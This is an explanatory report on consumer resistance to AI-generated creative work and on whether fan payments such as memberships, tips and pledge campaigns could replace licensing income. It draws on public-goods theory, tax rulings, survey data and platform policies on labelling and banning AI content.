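# Consumer Resistance to Generative AI and Whether Fan Payments Can Support Creators

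## How creators are paid and how consumers refuse AI work

Consumer-side resistance to generative AI means that audiences and buyers avoid, filter out, boycott or pay less for work made with software that produces text, images, music or video on request. The term excludes actions creators take on their own behalf, such as writers' and artists' lawsuits against AI companies and the 2023 strikes by the American screenwriters' and actors' unions, which were partly over AI (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025, *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*). Fan payments are money that individuals send directly to a creator through memberships, newsletters, tips and donations.

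Developers train generative AI on very large collections of existing work, and many of the people who made that work received nothing for it. Creators have asked for licence fees. If audiences who dislike AI work paid human creators directly instead, those payments might make up for licence fees that creators lose or never get. Judging whether this could happen requires some knowledge of how creators earn a living.

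### Where the money comes from

Few creators live on one kind of income. Future of Music Coalition's *Rethinking Music Artist Revenue Streams* groups most of musicians' traditional income into live performance, record sales, merchandise, and royalties from public performance or licensing. Visual artists in the United Kingdom combine sales with teaching, commissions, residencies and jobs outside art, according to the *Artists Livelihoods Report* (2026). Seven sources matter most for comparing fan payments with licence income.

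| Source | Who pays | What the money buys | Can the creator shut out people who do not pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of copies | A reader, listener or collector | A book, record, print or download | Yes, lending and piracy aside |
| Commission | A client | A new work made to order | Yes; without a client the work rarely exists |
| Advertising | An advertiser | The audience's attention | Possible, but it would shrink the audience on sale |
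| Licensing | A broadcaster, publisher, film producer or AI company | Permission to copy, perform, adapt or otherwise use a work | The creator can refuse permission; the public may still enjoy the work free |
| Paid subscription | A reader, listener or viewer | Continuing access to closed work | Yes |
| Membership | A fan | Usually extras, plus the satisfaction of helping | From the extras, yes; the main work is often free |
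| Tip or donation | Anyone | Nothing | No |

Creators earn money from advertising in two ways. A platform may share part of what it earns from advertisements placed beside a video, as Oxford Economics' *YouTube’s Creator Economy Impact* describes, or a company may pay the creator to promote its product, which is called a brand deal. In a survey of creators in the network of #paid, a firm that arranges brand deals, 81% had income from them, according to Net Influencer's *81 percent of creators rely on brand deals as primary income*. The network attracts creators who want brand deals, so the figure is a poor guide to creators in general.

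Licensing, like advertising, can provide income without charging the audience. A radio station pays for the right to play a song, and listeners hear it free. Licensing therefore suits creators whom the public does not know, such as a songwriter who may have written a famous song but has no fans. Future of Music Coalition notes that songwriters who did not perform typically relied on publishing income alone, which included mechanical royalties (a payment for each copy of a recording sold) and royalties for public performance.

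Bob Dylan sold his publishing catalogue to Universal in 2020 for a reported $300 million, and he now charges $5 a month on the membership platform Patreon for lectures and short stories, according to Clark in *Can Patreon un-enshittify the internet?*. The price of a catalogue is in effect a lump sum for the licensing income the buyer expects from it. Dylan would need 250,000 members paying $5 a month for twenty years to collect the same amount, before fees. Hardly anyone has a catalogue like Dylan's, but the comparison gives an idea of how differently licensing and membership income scale.

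Some AI companies now buy training licences, the newest kind of licence, which permit them to use works as data for building an AI model. Creators have little to sell if they cannot refuse permission, and how far they can refuse is a matter for the courts. Kyi and colleagues point out that AI companies defend their use of data by saying it is publicly available, but that public availability does not by itself make the use legal.

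### Gift, purchase and membership

A podcaster might release a free episode every week, sell a monthly bonus episode for $3, and keep a tip jar on her website. A listener who pays for the bonus episode is making a purchase, because he can't hear it otherwise. If he puts $3 in the tip jar instead, he is making a gift, because he would have heard the weekly show anyway.

Tax authorities have to make the same distinction, since value added tax applies to sales but not to gifts. Their standard case is that of Mr Tolsma, who played a barrel organ on a public road in the Netherlands and invited passers-by to leave money. HMRC's *VATSC06110*, a page of the British tax authority's staff manual, explains that the European Court of Justice held in 1994 that he was not selling a service, because he had no agreement with the passers-by and played whether they paid or not. A payment can still be a gift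 if the donor receives a small token of thanks, and HMRC's *VCHAR3400* gives the example of the poppy given to donors on Poppy Day. A podcaster who reads out the names of her tippers is probably still collecting gifts.

A membership is harder to classify. Say the podcaster now offers one at $10 a month, which includes the bonus episode and entry to a private chat group on Discord. How much of the $10 is a gift? There are at least three answers in use:

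- An older version of Patreon's *About Advanced Sales Tax Settings* works through almost exactly this case. It advises the creator to price each benefit as if it stood alone on a menu. If the episode would cost $3 and the chat group $2, the remaining $5 is "general support".
- Washington State, in guidance on crowdfunding that The Tax Adviser summarises, takes the minimum payment for a reward to be the reward's value. Someone who pledges $35 where $25 would have earned the same DVD has bought a $25 DVD and given $10. By that rule the whole $10 membership is a purchase, and only a listener who chose to pay more than $10 would be giving anything.
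- In British law no part of a payment that buys benefits can be a gift. HMRC's *VATVAL03500* rests this on the Tron Theatre in Glasgow, which invited people to sponsor a seat for £150 and gave them a brass plaque, a limited-edition print and priority booking. The theatre argued that some of the £150 was a donation. It lost on appeal.

So $5 of a $10 payment counts as a gift under the first method, and none of it does under the other two. Patreon has since rewritten its example so that the last $5 goes to recurring merchandise.

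None of these rules depends on what the listener wanted. In research reported in Patreon's older guide, just under 40% of members said they were interested in the benefits, and almost as many said they only wanted to support the creator and did not mind getting nothing back. The guide gives no date or sample for this research, so the evidence is rough, but it suggests that two members of the same $10 tier can be paying for such different reasons that one would leave if the bonus episodes stopped while the other would stay.

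The term *voluntary support* is best kept for money that a person could withhold and still enjoy the work, such as a tip, a donation, or the part of a pledge that exceeds the price of any benefit. By the podcaster's own pricing, $5 of her membership is voluntary support. A paid subscription to a newsletter that non-payers cannot read includes none, however much the subscriber likes the writer. The total paid through a membership platform therefore overstates how much fans give, because much of it pays for access or other benefits. At Patreon, that total is more than $2 billion a year, according to Axios' *Patreon crosses $10 billion creator payment milestone*.

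How a payment is classified also affects how much of it reaches the creator. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* let one person send another a gift inside an app without using Apple's payment system, provided that the gift is optional and the recipient gets all of it. A gift connected at any time with digital content must go through Apple's system. Insight Timer, a meditation app, began letting users tip their teachers in 2022, and Apple approved 47 updates that included the feature. In late 2023, Apple's reviewers decided that the tips were purchases of digital goods and subject to its 30% fee, according to MacRumors' *Insight Timer CEO Upset With Apple's Abrupt Enforcement of App Store Rules* (2024). On a $5 tip, that platform fee (the share kept by whoever handles the payment) is $1.50.

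Most creators who earn from fans deliberately mix free and paid work. According to Clark, creators on Patreon usually built an audience elsewhere by giving work away, then sold exclusive material to their most devoted fans. The rest of the audience enjoys work that others pay for, which creators accept because new members find them through the free work.

### What refusing AI work does with the money

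A person can dislike AI work, and even decline to buy it, without paying a human creator. Consumer resistance takes several forms, which differ in how directly they contribute to creators' income.

The simplest way for consumers to refuse AI work is to avoid it. If a listener skips an AI-narrated podcast and spends the half hour on a human podcaster's show, the podcaster may earn a little from advertising, but if she goes for a walk instead, no creator earns anything. She also has to know which podcasts use AI, and for that she often has to rely on AI disclosure, a label or statement that generative AI was used in a work.

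Consumers who want to filter out AI content depend on platforms to do it. TikTok has tested a slider for AI content and Pinterest has introduced its own controls, according to Quartz. TikTok's control reduces the amount of AI video in a feed but doesn't remove it all, as Sentinel Colorado explains. Such tools work only as well as the labels they rely on. In March 2026 the publication Indicator found that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI as AI-generated while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. Labelling may improve, since Meta said on December 2, 2026 that it would limit the reach of realistic AI content that lacks a label. However, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts whether the company will enforce the rule effectively. Even a perfect filter would only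 redirect attention to whatever the platform recommends next, and any advertising money would go to whoever made that.

A boycott takes money away from a seller, but that money doesn't necessarily go to human artists. The buyer may choose a competitor who employs them, or may keep the money. Boycotts can also hurt human creators, since readers who refuse a novel because its publisher used an AI-generated cover deprive the novelist of royalties too. Public anger is sometimes directed at individual creators as well as companies. According to Cobb (2026), in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning*, other creators and their business partners began to reconsider their own use of AI after the video maker and author Hank Green made headlines for his in 2026. Such pressure would move money to another human if it led a creator to hire an illustrator or an editor, but not if she merely stopped using AI.

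That leaves paying more for human work, which comes closest to getting money to creators. How much a creator gains depends on the contract. An illustrator who took a flat fee for a book cover gets nothing from a higher cover price, an author on a percentage royalty gets a share of the increase, and an author who publishes her own book gets most of it. The gain also depends on why human work sells for more than AI work. If readers pay $10 for a human-written book and $6 for an AI-written one, they may have become willing to pay more for the human book, or they may only have marked down the AI book. The human author is better off only in the first case.

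A rise in fan payments is not, by itself, evidence of resistance to AI. Fans were paying creators on Patreon long before generative AI was common. When Patreon's chief executive, Jack Conte, explained the recent growth in paid memberships to Axios, he credited the free memberships introduced in 2023 and the company's investment in its product.

### What "replace" could mean

The claim that fan payments could replace licensing revenue can mean at least three things, and the same facts can make it true in one sense and false in another.

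- **Same total:** fans pay creators, taken together, as much as licensing did.
- **Same people:** the money reaches those whom licensing paid.
- **Same new work:** creators go on making as much new work as they would have made with the licensing money.

Suppose ten songwriters each earn $5,000 a year from licensing, $50,000 in all. Licensing then stops, and fans begin to pay $50,000 a year in memberships, with $45,000 going to the one songwriter who has a popular video channel. The total is unchanged, but the other nine have lost most of this income. If they take other jobs and stop writing, fewer songs get written and the new-work test fails. It may still pass if they already had other jobs and keep writing in the evenings. Total payments could even halve without reducing the number of new songs, if most of the licensing money had been going to the owners of songs written decades ago.

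Which test matters depends on why one thinks creators should be paid. Kyi and colleagues describe two justifications for copyright. One is that it encourages people to make new work, in which case the new-work test is the relevant one. The other, which goes back to John Locke, is that people have a right to the fruits of their labour. In that case, paying other people does not make up for failing to pay the creator, however large the total.

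The same-people test is hard to pass because fan payments require an audience that knows the creator, and most creators have a small one. For *Musicians at work in the platform and AI era*, de Rijk and Prey (2026) surveyed 1,198 musicians in Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea. They recruited volunteers through social media advertising and local networks, so the sample is not random, but it is large and includes many working professionals. About 84% had fewer than 10,000 followers on their most-followed platform. If one follower in a hundred paid $5 a month, a musician with 10,000 followers would earn $6,000 a year before fees, and one with 1,000 would earn $600.

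Those sums are less meagre when compared with what the musicians already earned. In the previous year, 26% had no income from music and another 29% made less than €1,000. Fewer than one in ten visual artists surveyed for Creative United's *Understanding UK artists' livelihoods* earned over £25,000 from selling their work. For a creator who receives little or nothing from licences, a few dozen members could bring in more than the licensing income they are supposed to replace. Licensing money also goes to whoever owns the rights, which may be a publisher, a record company or the buyer of a catalogue, so fan payments can reach creators who receive nothing from licensing.

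The new-work test is the hardest to apply because it requires knowing how much work a lost licence fee would have paid for, which depends on what the recipient would have done with the money. Payment records can show the total paid and, if they name the recipients, who was paid.

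## Economic theory of voluntary payment and refusal

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who do not pay. An essay posted free online meets both conditions. A newsletter behind a paywall meets only the first, because the writer can exclude people who do not pay. Public goods theory therefore applies most directly to voluntary support, such as tips and donations.

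Paul Samuelson, who gave public goods their modern definition in 1954, doubted that people would pay for them voluntarily. Someone who can enjoy a work whether or not he pays does best by hiding how much he wants it. Samuelson wrote that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, 2026). Economists call the resulting behaviour free-riding, which means enjoying a work that others pay for.

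### Why gifts leave free work underfunded

Suppose a writer plans a series of fifty essays that anyone can read for free. Each essay costs her $1,000 in time and research, or $50,000 for the series. She has 10,000 readers, and the series is worth $10 to each of them. Together they value it at $100,000, twice its cost, so it is worth writing. If every reader gave $5, the writer would cover her costs and each reader would still be $5 better off.

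One reader considers giving $60. His gift would pay for 6% of one essay, and that share is worth $120 to the whole readership but only 1.2 cents to him. If readers care only about their own reading, each keeps the $60 and nobody gets any essays.

In real audiences, some people do give. If 3% of the readers give $60 each, the writer receives $18,000, enough for eighteen essays. If she adds extras for supporters and the conversion rate (the share of an audience that pays) rises to 5%, she receives $30,000. To cover the whole series, she would need 834 readers, a little over 8%, to give $60 each. With fewer, she has to find the rest of the money elsewhere, cut the series short or work for less.

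A larger audience raises the essays' total value, but each reader's incentive is still 1.2 cents. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that if people give only because they want the good to exist, the fraction who contribute shrinks towards zero as the group grows. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) shows that when a project needs everyone's consent and each person alone knows what it is worth to them, the chance that the group agrees to a worthwhile project also falls towards zero as the group grows.

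The same theory implies that if many fans already give to a creator, they will replace nearly all of a lost licence fee. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard model, in which donors want the work to be funded and treat money from other sources as a substitute for their own. If the creator loses a $20,000 licence fee, donors will together give almost $20,000 more. But this requires many donors who care only about the work itself, and Andreoni's result is that a large audience with that motive would contain hardly any donors.

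### Why some people pay anyway

Altruism doesn't eliminate free-riding. A reader who wants others to have a writer's essays can still leave the paying to someone else who wants the same thing. In *Reciprocity*, Sugden (1984) makes this objection to theories that explain giving by concern for other people's welfare.

Andreoni (1990) answered in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* that people also get something from the act of giving, which he called a "warm glow". He listed social pressure, guilt and sympathy as other possible motives. The warm glow is a private benefit that a reader gets only by giving his own money, so he can't free-ride on other people's payments. That would explain why someone pays $60 towards essays worth $10 to him.

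With warm glow, the theory also predicts that donors would replace only part of a creator's lost licence fees. Andreoni found that when donors enjoy giving for its own sake, government grants to a charity displace only part of their gifts. Donors would likewise respond only partly to a creator's loss, because their pleasure in giving depends little on how short of money the creator is. Fans can get the same pleasure from supporting a favourite podcaster who never had any licensing income, so their payments may not go to the creators who lost the most. The theory is compatible with 3% of readers giving or with 30%, so the likely share has to be estimated from field evidence on tips and donations.

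Sugden preferred a moral explanation, which was that most people think free-riding is wrong when others are contributing. Under his principle of reciprocity, a person who benefits from any group's efforts asks how much he would want every member, himself included, to give. He must give that much if the others do. If some give less, he need only match the member who gives least.

Under this duty, our reader in the essay example owes nothing even if he learns that 300 people have paid. If he and those 300 each put in $1, they would buy about a third of an essay, which is worth 6 cents to him, and he wouldn't want the group to spend its money that way. The group would need more than 5,000 members before $1 from everyone bought writing worth more than $1 to him. For a devoted fan who values the series at $200, the same third of an essay is worth $1.20. Reciprocity can therefore oblige a small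 group of enthusiasts to pay while leaving casual readers free to read without paying.

Sugden's rule can also leave a work with no funding, because the duty to give lapses when others do not give. If all 10,000 readers were alike, any common gift from nothing to $5 would be stable, so readers could follow the rule and fund the series fully or not at all. Laboratory games suggest that many people behave this way. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) cites an analysis of 18 studies in which 62% of participants were conditional cooperators, meaning that they gave more when others did. A creator may therefore encourage such readers by advertising that 300 people support her, and put them off by complaining that 97% of her readers pay nothing.

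### Benefits, tiers and pledges

Creators can also avoid relying on gifts by selling something that non-payers do not get. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) shows how much difference this makes in theory by comparing works open to all with works that a seller can restrict to those who pay. Suppose half of the writer's readers value the series at $16 and half at $4, so that the total is still $100,000. If the essays are open to everyone, she can't expect to collect more than $4 per reader by voluntary agreement, because readers who value the series at $16 have an incentive to claim they value it at only $4. She would raise $40,000, which is too little. A $10 paywall would bring in the 5,000 readers who value the series at $16 and raise exactly $50,000.

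The other 5,000 readers lose essays that were worth $20,000 to them, although giving them access would have cost the writer nothing. Norman found that with many consumers, a fixed fee of this kind is close to the best that any voluntary, self-financing scheme can do, so a loss like this is hard to avoid if such a scheme is to fund the work.

Most memberships avoid some of this waste by leaving the main work free and reserving only the extras for members. But the income then has to come from the extras. If each of the 500 members who pay $60 receives a print that costs $10 to make and post, the writer keeps $25,000 of the $30,000, and she has spent time on prints that she could have spent on essays. Extras also require different skills, and a good essayist may be bad at live video chats.

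Tiers are a form of price discrimination, charging people different amounts according to how much they are willing to pay. The writer might add a $200 tier with a yearly video call and a $20 tier with an e-book. If 50 of her 500 members move up and 400 new people join at the bottom, her income rises from $30,000 to $45,000, before the cost of the extras. However, she can't stop existing members from moving down. If 200 of those paying $60 decide they only want the e-book, she loses $8,000, as much as the new $20 members brought in. The tiers must therefore differ enough to keep keen fans from choosing the cheap one. Access to an essay can't create that difference by itself, because a reader either has access or doesn't.

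With a pledge, by contrast, the donor pays only if enough other people do. The cryptographers John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier proposed an early internet version in *Electronic Commerce and the Street Performer Protocol*, expecting cheap digital copying to make copyright unenforceable. In their scheme, an author announces that she will release her next novel once donations reach $100,000. A publisher holds the money and gives each donor a signed promise to return it, perhaps with interest, if the book does not appear by a set date. Once donations reach the target, the book becomes free to everyone, including people who gave nothing.

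The target can make a single pledge decisive. If all 10,000 readers of the essays pledge $5 towards a $50,000 target, any one who withdraws saves $5 but loses a series worth $10 to him, so he keeps his pledge. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, proved that this kind of fundraising game produces a worthwhile project whenever people play sensibly, in a precise technical sense. They assumed that everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else, which they called a very strong assumption. Ten thousand strangers don't know this about each other, so each can reason that the total will probably miss the target or pass it by a wide margin, whatever he does.

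A pledge campaign can also fail simply because people expect it to. Cason and two colleagues tested a remedy that one of them, Alex Tabarrok, had devised in 1998, in which donors get their money back plus a bonus if the campaign misses its target. Groups of ten people had two minutes to fund a project that cost 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each of them. A 20% bonus, offered only on pledges made in the first minute, raised the rate of successful campaigns by more than half. However, someone has to fund the bonus. If the essayist offered it on $40,000 of early pledges and missed her target, she would owe $8,000 in bonuses.

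A high target also increases the risk that the writer gets nothing. The 300 readers who gave $60 each would have paid for eighteen essays through ordinary gifts, but under a $50,000 target their pledges fall short and the writer receives no money. Kelsey and Schneier suggested releasing a novel chapter by chapter, with a small target for each, which reduces this risk. They still thought that voluntary contributions would never be a complete solution to paying creators. Pledges also work only for unreleased work, whereas a licence can earn money from a book published thirty years ago.

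### Why refusal is not compensation

These theories describe people deciding whether to pay for a work they want. It is harder to see how a boycott, in which consumers refuse to pay for AI work they don't want, could fund anyone. If 1,000 readers who would each have bought a $6 AI-written thriller refuse to buy it, the seller loses $6,000 in sales.

1. The seller of the thriller loses $6,000 in sales. At this point no human writer has received anything.
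2. The readers decide what to do with their money. Say 800 save it or spend it on something other than books, and 200 buy a human-written thriller for $10.
3. Retailers and publishers take their share. If the author keeps $4 a copy, authors gain $800.
4. The $800 goes to the authors whom those 200 readers chose. An author whose novels helped to train the AI model gets some of it only if she happens to be one of them.

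The result depends almost entirely on the second step. Authors would have gained $4,000 if all 1,000 readers had bought the human thriller, and nothing if none had. The boycott would have been equally effective against the AI seller in both cases.

Refusing to buy AI-generated books may have little effect on the company that built the AI model. Someone who generates thrillers for sale might pay it a flat monthly subscription whether or not the books sell. The company loses money only if he cancels, and it may sell the same model to programmers and offices that have no interest in fiction. Low sales might still drive some AI books off the market and make human ones easier to find, but a book that costs almost nothing to produce needs very few buyers to be worth publishing.

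Refusal does even less about past training. If a company copied a novel in 2022 to build a model, any claim the novelist has to payment concerns that copying. The claim doesn't grow when people buy the model's output, and if readers refused every AI book from now on, she would still have received nothing for the use of hers.

A boycott might achieve more as a threat. If consumers refuse AI work only from companies that have not paid for their training material, a company can win them back by buying licences. This could lead to payments, but only if consumers will accept AI work once the company has paid. Consumers who refuse all AI work give the company no reason to pay, because paying would not win them back.

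A licence avoids most of these difficulties because the AI company pays. If the fee is flat, the amount does not depend on whether the public likes AI thrillers. Free-riding is also less of a problem because the creator has to persuade only one company to pay, rather than thousands of readers to give, and if she can enforce her rights, the company cannot use her work without paying.

Some licences depend on consumers. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) divides proposals for paying creators into those that pay for training material in advance and those that share the revenue from what the AI produces. Shutterstock's Contributor Fund is of the first kind. The image library sells its collection to AI developers and passes on some of the proceeds to contributors, according to how much material they supplied. European Union bodies have considered a statutory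 licence, under which the law would grant AI developers permission in return for payment, so that creators too small to negotiate are paid too.

Revenue sharing ties creators' income to AI sales. If an AI company earns $1 million from generated music and owes musicians 10%, a boycott that cuts its revenue by a fifth also cuts the musicians' share from $100,000 to $80,000. A boycott meant to help musicians would therefore hurt them unless listeners spent enough on human music to make up the loss. Revenue sharing is also hard to administer because someone has to work out how much each song contributed to each output. Chaimanowong notes that the best-known method takes a lot of computation because it often means retraining the model on different subsets of the data.

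### What cheap AI work does to prices

Whether consumers who refuse to pay for AI work spend that money on human work instead depends partly on what else is for sale and at what price. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, modelled a market in which consumers differ in how much they will pay for quality. In the model, human creators' costs rise steeply with quality, while AI work can be improved at almost no extra cost up to a ceiling, set at 65% of the best human quality.

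Because AI quality has a ceiling, highly skilled creators can make work much better than the AI's and charge more for it. A creator whose work is only slightly better can't charge enough extra to cover her much higher costs, so she either starts using AI or leaves the market. The result is cheap AI work at the bottom, more expensive human work at the top and little in between, a gap that Zhang and Zhang call the "middle-class hollow".

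| Zhang and Zhang's simulated market | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| Consumers buying human work | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Price of AI work | – | 1.10 |
| Consumers buying AI work | – | 35.4% |

Human creators lose about 23% of their sales revenue in this simulation because they sell to slightly fewer people at a lower price. Only about one AI buyer in twenty used to buy human work. The rest bought nothing, because human work cost more than it was worth to them. If they joined a boycott, they would mostly go back to buying nothing, and human creators would gain very little. Human incomes depend more on the few buyers who are nearly indifferent between human and AI work.

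These numbers are not forecasts. In a second simulation, which follows 50 creators over time, nearly all leave the market before a core of about 18% recovers. Zhang and Zhang searched for settings under which some humans would survive, so the survival of a few is partly built in. The ceiling on AI quality matters even more, because consumers in the model buy human work only when it is better. If AI matched the best human work, they would have no reason to pay extra. A premium for human work would then have to come from buyers who care who made it, and the model doesn't include any.

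### Platforms that pay creators themselves

Chaimanowong makes the opposite assumption about quality, that neither consumers nor the platform can tell AI work from human work. The two differ in variety. A human creator bears some cost to make the kind of picture or video she likes, while an AI user gets a random draw from the model's typical output at no cost. Most creators turn to AI, which produces too much content for some tastes and too little for others. The platform loses money because some of its users find less to enjoy.

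The proposed remedy is a flat bonus for every work whose earnings exceed a set threshold. Works in neglected niches earn more because they have little competition. A human who knows such a niche can aim for it, while an AI user reaches it only by luck, so the bonus favours human work without requiring the platform to detect AI. Chaimanowong shows that a well-chosen threshold can raise both the platform's profit and the amount of valuable human work.

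The bonus needed to keep some creators working by hand depends on how well the AI covers people's tastes. In one worked case, some creators continue to work by hand without a bonus only if the AI devotes less than about 14% of its output to half of the audience. If the AI serves the whole audience nearly as well as human creators do, all creators use it unless the platform pays a large bonus. No bonus eliminates AI work entirely. The model also leaves out people who use AI as an assistant and put real effort into the result, which may be how many professionals use it.

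The bonus doesn't depend on anyone's generosity, which is its main advantage over tips and donations. But it pays for new work that does well on the platform, including AI work that succeeds by luck, and pays nothing for work that an AI company has already used in training. A songwriter with no audience of her own would get no more from it than from a membership page. The platform must also be willing to pay, and in another model, which Chaimanowong attributes to Luo, Manzoor and Yang, creators are better off with compensation but the platform earns most without it.

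## Surveys, boycotts and rules against AI-made work

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, many people say they care whether a person or an AI made a work. Far fewer say they would refuse to buy AI work, and there is little evidence that public anger has hurt sales.

### What people say about AI work

In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether they would like a painting more, less or the same if they really liked it and later found out that AI made it (*From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*). For the painting, 49% said they would like it less and 48% said their view would not change. For a song, 38% said they would like it less and 58% said they would feel the same. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so its results describe the public better than polls of volunteers do.

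People minded AI more in journalism and politics than in art. Fifty-six percent would like an informative news article less if AI had written it, and 71 percent would like a political candidate less if AI had helped with a speech. If these attitudes led to payments, journalists would probably gain more than musicians.

Dislike of AI art is strongest among young adults. Among adults under 30, 66% would like a painting less if they learned AI had made it, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Young people are also growing more worried about AI in general. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 55% of under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 31% in 2021. Among all adults the share rose from 37% to 52%, but all of that rise had happened by 2023. The question covers every use of AI, and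 71% of the 3,488 respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. People who fear for their jobs may still enjoy AI songs, so the answers are a poor guide to what people will buy.

Swedes were more hostile to AI books than Americans were to AI paintings, although the questions differ. *Bokbarometern 2026* (Berglund and Steiner, 2026) analysed a January 2026 survey, commissioned by the Swedish Publishers' Association, of 1,031 people from a randomly recruited panel. Asked how they felt about reading or listening to literature written wholly or partly with AI, 65% of respondents were negative, up from 58% a year earlier, and 3% were positive. Those who were "very" negative made up 40% of all respondents.

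About half of the respondents explained their answer, and most of those wanted a human voice behind the text. The next most common reason was loyalty to authors, who these readers think should be able to make a living from writing. "I want to be loyal to the human authors," one wrote in Swedish. Readers who only want a human voice can get it from a library book, but these loyal readers seem the most likely to pay a writer directly because they care about the writer's income.

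Attitudes also depend on which job the AI does. Berglund and Steiner cite a study of Swedish audiobook listeners who had tried AI narration. In that study, 54% liked the synthetic voices, but only 15% were positive about AI translation and 8% about AI writing. So a listener may insist on a human novelist but be happy with AI in place of a human narrator.

The largest poll on AI music, which Ipsos conducted for the streaming service Deezer (2025), surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries. Among the 6,791 who used streaming services, 45% wanted to filter out music made entirely by AI, and 40% said they would skip it without listening. But 66% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. The last two shares add up to 106%, so at least 6% of users gave both answers, which suggests that people do not think hard about such questions. Deezer also has an interest in the result, since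 it promotes itself as the streaming service that labels AI music.

Polls of video game players disagree most. Carless, in *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?*, reports a survey of about 3,800 users of Steam, the online game store, which his market research firm GameDiscoverCo ran from June 25 to July 2, 2026. It asked for their view on buying games that carry any kind of AI disclosure. Gamereactor's *Only 8% of Steam users say they wouldn't buy a game* gives the full breakdown:

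| View on buying a Steam game with an AI disclosure | Share |
|---|---|
| Absolutely no problem | 23.4% |
| Fine with it | 19.6% |
| Neutral | 25.6% |
| Not very keen | 23.3% |
| Would not buy it under any circumstances | 8% |

About 31% were therefore negative. But in a survey of 1,799 players that the research firm Quantic Foundry (2025) ran between October and December 2025, 85% were negative about generative AI in games, and 63% chose the most negative answer.

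Part of the gap may come from who answered. Quantic Foundry's respondents had just taken an online quiz about why they play games and then volunteered for more questions, which people with strong opinions are more likely to do. (Some news reports put the sample at nearly two million, but that is roughly how many people have ever taken the quiz.) GameDiscoverCo recruited players through giveaways, and Carless warns that they are more committed than most Steam users. The questions also differed: Quantic Foundry asked how players felt about AI in games, while GameDiscoverCo asked about buying such games, which a player might do despite disliking AI art.

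Many players also distinguish between uses of AI. In about half of the 2,100 usable written answers to GameDiscoverCo, players accepted AI for some purposes but not others, most often for programming. Quantic Foundry's respondents were most hostile to AI artwork, music and dialogue, but half were neutral or positive about using AI to adjust a game's difficulty. Players who make these distinctions might still buy a game whose programmers used AI, but they are a possible source of demand for human artists.

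### Backlashes and sales

Respondents give up nothing by answering this way. A player can tell a pollster that he will never buy a game made with AI without having to skip one that all his friends are playing. Sales records and experiments with real money are better tests, but a few public disputes already give some idea of what happens in practice.

Two successful video games, *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* and *Crimson Desert*, drew heavy criticism after people found that the developers had used generative AI for placeholder images. Both still sold millions of copies, according to Gamereactor, but this is weak evidence that nobody refused to buy. If a $50 game would have sold 3 million copies without the controversy, and 8% of those buyers stayed away, it would still sell 2.76 million. Nobody looking at the total would notice the missing 240,000 copies, but the developer and the store would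 have lost $12 million in sales between them. Placeholder images are also a minor use of AI, and a game with AI-written dialogue might have done worse.

DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) reports that AI music acts were among the most streamed artists on Spotify in November 2025, even though many listeners were uneasy about them. On Deezer, by contrast, AI tracks made up 34% of daily uploads that autumn but only about 0.5% of streams. Deezer judged that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, with plays faked to collect royalties. The 0.5% share doesn't show a boycott, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and most new songs of any kind find few listeners.

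Buyers can also avoid AI work more because of its quality than on principle. On CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, AI-made models were about one in six uploads but only 2.6% of sales. The chief executive told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, that customers found human-made models better. Buyers who choose on quality will switch if the AI-made models improve.

Booksellers and publishers have faced anger too. James Daunt, chief executive of the American bookshop chain Barnes & Noble, said he would stock AI-written books if they were labelled as such and customers wanted them. Readers protested online, according to The Daily Wire's *Readers Are Waging War On AI Slop*, but it is unclear from the protests whether anyone bought fewer books from the chain.

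In spring 2026, the publisher Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* from distribution. Holistic News' *What We Lose When a Machine Writes the Novel* reports that *The New York Times* had presented evidence suggesting substantial use of AI in the text. A withdrawal cuts a publisher's sales of a book far more than a boycott by 8% of readers could. Only one company has to act, so authors and publishers may fear exposure even if most readers would have bought the book anyway.

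### Filters, bans and certificates

Platforms and authors' organisations help consumers avoid AI work in several ways.

Pinterest, where people search for and collect images, lets users turn off AI images by subject, so someone planning a kitchen can remove them from home décor and keep them elsewhere. According to Social Media Today, the setting hides an image only if Pinterest's system can tell that AI made it. Pinterest relies partly on metadata, information stored inside the image file, where AI software can record that it made the picture. IPTC, the news industry body that maintains the metadata standard, describes how Pinterest uses this metadata for its labels. The method works well when the software adds the record and nobody removes it, but a screenshot is a new file and will usually lack the record.

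Deezer instead analyses the sound for signatures that music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in their output, so its detection does not depend on the uploader's honesty. It tags the tracks it identifies and removes them from automatic recommendations and from playlists that its editors compile, but listeners can still search for them. The tags cover only music made entirely by AI, so a song with human vocals over an AI backing track could escape them.

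In January 2026 Bandcamp, a site where fans buy music and merchandise from musicians, banned music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, Rolling Stone UK reported. It wanted fans to be confident that a person had made the music they found there. The rules also forbid using AI to imitate particular artists or styles. Users can report tracks that sound artificial, and Bandcamp may remove music merely because it suspects AI was used, according to The Decoder's *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music*.

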